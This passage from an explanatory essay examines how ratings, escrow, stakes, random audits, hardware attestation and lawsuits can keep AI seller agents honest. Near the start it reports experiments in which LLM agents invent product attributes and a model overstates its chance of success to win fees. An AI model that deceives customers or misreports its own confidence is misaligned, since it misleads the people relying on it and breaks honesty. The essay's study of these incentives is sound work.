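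The warning also included an instruction. One version ended "Reverse that specific change this round". The researchers interpret the result as self-interested honesty, because the agents lied when there was no penalty for lying and stopped when there was one. But agents in the conditions without a penalty never received the warning. They might have obeyed it there too, so the experiment can't show whether agents stopped lying out of self-interest or because they were following an instruction.

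Some other results also suggest that the agents were not planning ahead. When every round's prompt warned that false claims lead to complaints and lost sales, the agents often gave this as their reasoning, yet their fabrication rate stayed near 50 percent. When the warning appeared only in the round after their reputation fell, they went back to inventing attributes once it had recovered. Liu's model predicts similar cycles for sellers who deliberately rebuild a record and then exploit it, but here the disappearance of the warning is a simpler explanation. The agents were also poor at calculated cheating. When told to lie just little enough to stay inside the tolerance band, they lied too much and lost their reputations.

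### A reputation that the seller misjudges

An agent may take its reputation into account and still misjudge how much it is worth. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, tested this with gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025. The model plays an assistant that earns a fee each time a user hands it a task. The researchers tell it whether its chance of success is 85 or 15 percent, and it reports one of those figures to the user. The user is simulated with a formula that estimates the chance of success using Bayes' rule. This simulated user hands over the task if the estimate is high enough, and sees the outcome only if it handed over the task. The game has two rounds, and the researchers prompt the model to maximize its fees.

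The model claimed an 85 percent chance on 56 percent of the tasks where it had been given a 15 percent chance. To see whether it weighed the future correctly, let W be the weight on this round's fee and 1 − W the weight on the next. A false claim earns the fee now, but the task then fails 85 percent of the time. If a failure would end the user's trust, making the false claim every time is worthwhile when

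W > 0.85(1 − W), or W > 0.46.

The experiment used weights of 0.05, 0.25, 0.45 and 0.65. False claims hardly changed across the first three and rose by 12 percentage points at the last, so the model responded at about the right place. But it responded the same way, with a rise of 16 points, when the user trusted it enough to forgive a failure. In that case a false claim would not reduce the model's income, so a calculating agent would always make one. The model did not always do so because it underestimated its income in the next round, putting it at 44 percent of the fee on average when the user was certain to pay.

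This mistake made the model more honest than the theory predicts. Relying on it would be risky, however, because the model's response to reputation depended on what the prompt asked for. When the prompt asked only for a report, false claims rose by 10 points between the lowest and highest values of W, and hardly changed with the user's trust in the model's honesty. When the prompt also asked for a prediction of what the user would do, W made almost no difference, but greater trust raised false claims by 41 points. The model responded to both W and trust only when it had to write down the payoffs it expected from each report in each round.

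In the theory, the discount factor is a fixed trait of the seller, but the weight this agent places on future payoffs seems to depend partly on the layout of the prompt.

Fees also made the model's stated confidence less useful to a buyer. On real mathematics questions, where it wasn't told the odds, the model was overconfident by 9.6 percentage points outside the game and 19.2 in it. Among answers given with at least 90 percent confidence, the share that were right fell from 87 to 74 percent.

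### Who has a reputation to lose?

In the theory, the same seller chooses how to behave, keeps the profit and suffers when customers leave. When the seller is an AI, different parties can fill these roles.

The running agent writes the listing or does the work, but it may exist only for a single task. Future sales affect its behavior only if somebody puts them into its instructions or memory. All of the market experiments did this by giving agents a history of past rounds and usually an objective that covered future rounds. If a shop starts a new agent for every order and gives it no record of earlier ones, that agent has no future sales to consider.

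The underlying model lasts longer, but a bad rating doesn't change it unless the developer uses such ratings in training. The developer has its own reputation, mainly among the businesses that pay for the model, but some of them may care more about how well an agent sells than about how honest it is. If buyers judged sellers by their model, all the owners using that model would also share the punishment for cheating, and too little of it would fall on the owner whose agent cheated. Suppose a thousand owners use the same model, and one agent's cheating costs them a total of 100 in future profit, shared equally. That agent's owner saves 2 by cheating and loses only 0.10.

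The owner is therefore the best candidate for the long-run player. It keeps the profits, holds the account that buyers rate, and can rewrite the prompt or change the model. Erlei and Meub's results suggest that this control is effective, since one sentence about fairness almost eliminated under-repair. Reputation could then discipline AI sellers even if the agents ignore it, as long as owners watch their ratings and act on them, though an agent can make thousands of sales before its owner reads the first complaint.

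An agent's owner may be able to earn buyers' trust without a track record by disclosing the agent's objective. In the experiments in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025), human experts could delegate their decisions to a language model and choose its objective. They most often chose to maximize the joint payoff or their own. When buyers could see the objective, sellers whose model served both sides won customers from sellers with self-interested models and from human experts, and the market became much more efficient. These gains disappeared when the objective was hidden. Each market lasted one round, so future sales played no part.

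The published objective worked like the honest commitment type in reputation models, except that buyers could identify it at once. They could rely on it because the experimenters guaranteed it was real. Outside the experiment, an owner could publish one prompt and run another, or replace the model and keep the same name. Buyers would then be like the customers in Mailath and Samuelson's model, who can never be sure that a firm still has the same owner.

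### When nobody knows which model misbehaved

A model provider with a lot to lose will still behave badly if nobody can trace the damage to it. Shaki, Hartman and colleagues (2026) study this problem mathematically in *Who Is Really Playing?*, without testing any actual model. In their setting, a few providers each advise many clients, who interact with one another and follow their provider's advice. Everyone can see what the clients did, but not who advised them.

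Suppose three providers advise 80, 10 and 10 percent of the clients in some role, and one day 1 percent of those clients break an agreed pattern of behavior. Any of the three could be responsible. If the other two punish the wrong provider, the threat of punishment won't deter the one that cheated.

Shaki and colleagues prove that patient providers can overcome this. Their version of the folk theorem uses strategies from which no provider could gain more than a tiny amount by departing. The strategies work by reviewing one provider at a time:

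1. All providers normally follow the agreed pattern. At secret, random moments, the provider under review runs a test by telling all its clients in each role to take some other action.
2. If another provider cheats in the same way at the same moment, the total change is larger than the reviewed provider could have caused alone. A provider with 10 percent of clients can't produce an 11 percent shift. This clears the reviewed provider, and the review moves on to the next.
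3. If departures from the pattern are too frequent for the tests to explain, and nothing has cleared the provider under review, the others punish it for a fixed time and then resume.

A provider that cheats while another provider is under review can't gain much, because its cheating will soon coincide with a test and move the review along. When its own turn comes, the other providers are following the pattern, so nothing clears it.

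The theorem shows that cooperation is possible in principle even when authorship is hidden, but its conditions are demanding. Providers must know one another's market shares, or at least how likely different shares are. Clients must follow advice exactly, and the populations must be so large that chance doesn't noticeably affect the totals. Each provider must also care about its clients' combined payoff, and punishing a provider means harming clients who only followed its advice. Clients in the model never switch providers, so the model leaves out the loss of customers that gives an ordinary seller a reason to protect its reputation.

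## What can be added where ratings are not enough?

Sellers have a reason to stay honest when

gain from cheating ≤ extra chance of detection × loss after detection.

Ratings can reveal poor work, but the only penalty they create is the loss of future sales. They have little effect on a seller who plans to leave soon or whose customers can't tell good work from bad. Other remedies withhold what the seller would gain from poor work, make that work easier to detect, or add a penalty that doesn't depend on future customers.

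### Holding back the payment

In an escrow arrangement, a third party holds the buyer's payment until a judge accepts the delivery. In the running example, suppose the judge releases the payment after a good outcome and refunds the buyer after a bad one. At a price p, honest effort earns the seller 0.9p − 2 on average, and cheating earns 0.1p. Honest effort earns more than cheating at any price above 2.50, even on a seller's last sale.

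Escrow also avoids the loss that bad luck causes under ratings. Buyers who know they will be refunded after a bad outcome will bid the full 10, so an honest seller averages 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7. That is the full commitment payoff, compared with at most 6.75 under ratings. Unlucky sellers still lose payments, but the money goes back to the buyers, so no value is lost overall.

These results depend on a judge who is accurate, honest and cheap. Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ERC-8183*, propose a standard escrow for jobs that AI agents do for one another on public blockchains. Each job has a client, a provider and an evaluator, who acts as judge:

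1. The client creates the job, names the evaluator and sets a deadline. The client and provider agree on a price.
2. The client pays the price into a smart contract, a program on the blockchain that holds the money. The client can't withdraw it after that.
3. The provider submits a reference to the finished work, such as a hash, a short code calculated from a file that changes if the file does.
4. The evaluator either accepts the work, which releases the payment, or rejects it, which refunds the client.
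5. If the deadline passes without a decision, anyone can trigger a refund to the client.

The draft standard has no appeals process, so a dishonest evaluator can decide as it likes.

The client can be the evaluator, but this brings back the problem with sending an invoice after delivery. A one-time client who already has the work gains by rejecting it and taking the money back. The client can also wait, because the money is refunded at the deadline even if the provider has submitted good work. This arrangement is safe for providers only if the client has a reputation to protect.

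An independent evaluator doesn't have that temptation but might take a bribe. A seller who saves 2 by cheating would pay up to 2 for a guaranteed approval. In *ERC-8183*, a 2026 forum thread about the standard of the same name, a developer proposes that evaluators put up a stake and points out that the loss must exceed the gain from corruption. If only one corrupt verdict in ten is detected, the stake has to be more than 20 to outweigh a bribe of 2.

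The evaluator might also be the seller under another name. As a developer explains in the *ERC-8183* thread, a contract can check that the two use different accounts, but not that different people control them. The proposed remedy is to draw evaluators at random from a pool whose members have put up stakes. A seller that controls a fifth of the pool would still get its own evaluator one time in five, and the lowest price that keeps it honest would rise from 2.50 to about 3.13.

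Some evaluators are honest but can't judge the work. The *ERC-8183* thread describes a job on which an evaluator reported insufficient confidence and then approved the work anyway. The standard doesn't let evaluators abstain, and in that version of the system an evaluator who let the deadline pass would have lost part of its stake. The sample code from Crapis and colleagues makes this worse, because it pays evaluators only when they approve the work.

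### When judging costs more than the job

An evaluator's fee can easily exceed the price of a small job. The *ERC-8183* thread describes a test system that charged 0.5 percent of the job's price and gave the evaluator 80 percent of that, or less than half a cent on a one-dollar job. Its developers switched to a fixed fee, but if that fee is higher than the job's price, the contract takes the whole price and the provider gets nothing.

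Ramji and colleagues give $1.00 as an example of a minimum charge, which is a hundred times the median x402 payment of one cent. Transaction costs are a problem even if the evaluator works for free. A job needs at least five blockchain transactions to create it, set the price, deposit the payment, submit the work and accept it. If each cost $0.017, the average Ramji and colleagues give for settling an x402 payment, five would cost $0.085.

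*Accidentally built ERC-8183*, an operator's account of running a job market for AI agents, recommends settling small tasks in batches and keeping full escrow for more valuable work. Five hundred one-cent requests would become a single $5 payment. Batching also gives the evaluator enough answers for a statistical test, which can sometimes detect substitutes that can't be detected from a single answer, such as a compressed copy of the advertised model.

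Escrow therefore suits tasks worth at least several dollars whose results an independent party can check. If the task is to write a program that must pass agreed tests, another program can act as evaluator. For a market forecast or legal advice, the evaluator may be no better at judging quality than the client. The trade outlet CryptoSlate lists stakes, cryptographic proofs and secure hardware as possible backing for evaluators' judgments, but considers none of them a settled standard yet.

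### Putting the seller's own money at risk

A stake is money that the seller deposits and loses if someone proves it cheated. The warrants in Lei and colleagues' simulated market were stakes on individual claims. Gatta and colleagues calculate how large a stake must be to deter a seller who could steal what customers entrust to it. In their model, v is the business entrusted to the seller in one period, θ the share it can steal, f its fee per unit of business, and κ the cost of starting again after a theft. A stake adds k, the amount deposited per unit of business, and a, the cost of tying up one unit of stake for one period, since the seller can't use that money for anything else.

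A thief takes θv, loses the stake kv and pays κ, for a total of (θ − k)v − κ. An honest seller earns fv in fees and bears a cost of akv for the stake. If we ignore the cost of good service, honesty pays at least as well as theft when

(f − ak)v ≥ (θ − k)v − κ.

Dividing by v and collecting the terms in k gives

k ≥ [θ − f − κ/v]/(1 − a).

With θ = 0.5, f = 0.1, κ = 0.05, v = 1 and a = 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.35/0.95, so the stake must be about 37 percent of the value entrusted to the seller.

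Gatta and colleagues call this threshold "myopic" because it compares only one period's income. Future business can reduce the stake needed. Suppose an honest seller expects the same business every period, while a thief pays to start again under a new name but never earns anything under it. The required stake falls to about 28 percent at δ = 0.5, and at δ = 0.9 the seller stays honest without one. Stakes matter most for sellers with little future business to lose.

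The cost of good service, by contrast, raises the required stake, because a seller who steals avoids that cost. If this cost is 0.05 per period, the one-period threshold rises from 37 to 42 percent, so a platform that used the simple formula would set the stake too low for an impatient seller.

Honest sellers pay for the system too. At a stake of 37 percent, tying up the money costs a seller 0.018 per period, or 18 percent of its fee income. Gatta and colleagues prove that a larger stake can only lower the value of a seller's business, so it takes away some of the future profit that gives the seller a reason to protect its reputation. They suggest that the platform could invest the deposits and pay sellers the return.

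The stake must be calculated on everything the seller could steal at once. If a thousand customers have each prepaid $100, a stake of 37 percent of the total is $37,000. A newcomer may not have that much. Friedman and Resnick found the same problem with entry fees.

Stakes also depend on proof of misconduct. Someone has to decide when a seller loses its deposit, and a seller whose cheating goes unnoticed gets the full amount back. Stakes therefore work best against misconduct that leaves a clear record, such as an agent running off with funds it was managing or a reseller shutting down while holding customers' prepaid credit. They do much less to stop a host from quietly serving a compressed model.

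### Checking at random

Random audits can catch cheating that customers miss. Let q be the probability that an audit catches a seller who cheats on a given sale, and L the penalty if it does. If cheating also costs the seller an average of F in future profit through ratings, honesty pays when

qL + F > c.

Suppose customers rate so few sales that F is only 0.50. With c = 2, the audits must then add an expected penalty of more than 1.50. If an auditor checks one sale in 20 and always detects cheating, L must exceed 30.

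Auditors also make mistakes. Suppose they catch 90 percent of the cheating they audit but wrongly fail 1 percent of honest work. Cheating then raises the chance of a penalty by 0.05 × 0.89 = 0.0445, so L must be at least 33.70. An honest seller loses about 0.017 per sale to false alarms. If customers' ratings had to deter cheating equally well, with the usual 10 percent chance of a bad rating after honest work and 90 percent after cheating, an honest seller would lose about 0.19 per sale. Audits are less wasteful because a failed audit is 90 times as likely after cheating as after honest work, while a bad rating is only nine times as likely.

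Fewer audits save money but require larger penalties. If the auditor checked only one sale in a thousand, the penalty would have to be nearly 1,700. A seller with less than that could close down instead of paying, so the threat would not deter it. A stake ensures that the penalty can be collected. With a stake of 100, the auditor would need to check at least 1.7 percent of sales.

The arithmetic assumes that the seller cannot tell an audited sale from any other. If the seller recognizes four audits in five and behaves well in those, only the remaining fifth of audits can catch it cheating, so the penalty has to be five times as large. The auditor must also be independent of the seller, because an auditor that the seller chooses and pays may lose the work if it reports too many failures.

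Random audits work well for services where the auditor has a reliable standard to compare against. To audit a host of open models, for example, the auditor can run its own copy of the model and apply the statistical tests developed for APIs. To audit data labels, it can hide items with known answers among the items to be labeled. Audits are weaker against inflated bills for hidden reasoning, because the auditor depends on records that the provider controls.

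### Hardware that identifies the program

Some processors can provide evidence of which program they are running. They keep the program in an isolated area, called a trusted execution environment, which protects it from tampering by the machine's operator. The processor hashes the software and the model in that area and signs the hash with a key that the customer can trace to the processor's manufacturer. The customer's software then checks the signature on this statement, called an attestation, and compares the hash with the one published for the advertised model.

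If the customer sends no requests until this check succeeds, the provider can't earn anything by substituting another model. The check doesn't rely on the model's answers, so it can detect even a compressed copy that does just as well on every test of ability.

Cai and colleagues measured the cost with a Llama model of eight billion parameters on one Nvidia H100 processor:

| Measure | Requests at once | Without protection | With protection |
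| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens per second | 1 | 117 | 99 |
| Tokens per second | 64 | 971 | 943 |
| Wait for the first token | 1 | 65 ms | 71 ms |
| Wait for the first token | 64 | 68 ms | 79 ms |

With 64 requests at a time, throughput fell by only 3 percent. If the whole cost of honest effort in the running example were computing time, this slowdown would raise that cost from 2 to about 2.06. Attestation would then cost an honest seller about 0.06, much less than the 0.25 it loses to bad luck under ratings. With one request at a time, attestation would cost about 0.36, which is more than that loss. The test used a small model on a single processor, so the cost may differ for large models running on many processors.

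Providers have to volunteer for this kind of checking, have suitable hardware and let others verify the software. Someone also has to publish hashes that customers can trust. Cai and colleagues see adoption as the main barrier. A provider that cheats has good reason to refuse, though refusing would look suspicious if most honest competitors took part.

Customers must also trust the chip's manufacturer. An attestation covers only what happens inside the protected area, so a gateway between the customer and the chip could still truncate a long conversation before passing it on. Customers also have to check that their connection ends inside the protected area, because otherwise a provider could show an attestation from one machine and answer from another.

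Attestation is different from a simple hashed record, though the two are easily confused. In the *ERC-8183* thread, one operator describes attaching hashes of the input, the output and the named model to every answer. Anyone can then check that the record hasn't changed since. But the operator's own software creates the record and could have named the wrong model from the start.

Attestation works best for hosts of open-weight models, because anyone can download the model and calculate its hash. A company with a secret model could publish only the hash, which would let customers confirm that a reseller was serving the genuine model. An attestation can't show that an answer is correct or that an agent did its task well, and it doesn't help with labels that people are supposed to write.

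### Lawsuits compared with ratings

Like a stake, a lawsuit can threaten a seller who has no future sales to lose. *Cooperation Without Enforcement?* (Bakos and Dellarocas, 2002) compares lawsuits with ratings in the same kind of market as Dellarocas's. In its legal system, a buyer can sue after any sale. Each side then pays legal costs K whatever the verdict, and a buyer who wins receives damages D.

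Courts make mistakes too. Bakos and Dellarocas give a case with the same error rates as the running example, in which the court finds for the buyer 90 percent of the time after a bad outcome and 10 percent of the time after a good one. Damages have to be high enough for disappointed buyers to sue, which requires 0.9D > K. They also have to be low enough to discourage satisfied buyers from suing, which requires 0.1D < K. A seller expects to lose K + 0.9D from each bad outcome, and cheating makes a bad outcome 80 percentage points more likely. The seller is therefore honest if

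0.8(K + 0.9D) > 2.

An honest seller's work still fails one time in ten, and each failure leads to a lawsuit that costs the two sides 2K between them. The average waste is 0.2K per sale. Under ratings, an honest and patient seller loses 0.25 per sale, so ratings waste less when K is above 1.25. The general condition is

K > c/[2(β − α)].

For a good worth 10, almost any lawsuit would cost more than 1.25. If K were above 30, the threat of lawsuits would waste more than honest service is worth, so the two sides together would be better off with constant cheating and no lawsuits.

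This comparison favors ratings partly because it assumes every buyer leaves an honest rating. If 20 percent of ratings are wrong at random, an honest seller loses 1.08 per sale, and ratings waste less only when K is above 5.40. The model also leaves out settlements, which would make the legal system cheaper. In 2002, Bakos and Dellarocas expected computers to cut the cost of ratings much more than the cost of courts, which depend on human work. AI may make that assumption less safe now.

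Lawsuits have another advantage over ratings when buyers don't share information. Suppose a seller has a discount factor of 0.9 from one sale to the next and serves 12 separate groups of customers in turn. A bad rating in one group affects only the seller's next sale to that group, 12 sales later, so the effective discount factor is 0.9¹², or 0.28. In the running example, ratings deter cheating only if this factor is at least 0.31, so the seller would cheat every group. Lawsuits would deter it just as well as if the groups shared information. An AI provider whose customers share information only within their own companies may be in a similar position.

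Bakos and Dellarocas expected reputation to be especially important for professional services such as medicine and accounting, because lawsuits over them are expensive and courts find their quality hard to verify. A customer who wants to sue over suspected model substitution faces the same obstacles. A contract can make the court's task easier by naming the exact model, stating how far the provider may compress it and specifying which audit will settle a dispute.

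Customers with small losses can share the cost of a lawsuit. If a million people each lose 50 cents, none of them will sue alone, but a joint lawsuit costing $200,000 would cost each of them only 20 cents. A regulator can do something similar by acting for all of them.

Liability is therefore best suited to large contracts with established providers and to widespread overcharging that leaves a record. It offers little protection against the mostly anonymous resellers that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues studied, because a cheated buyer would not know whom to sue.
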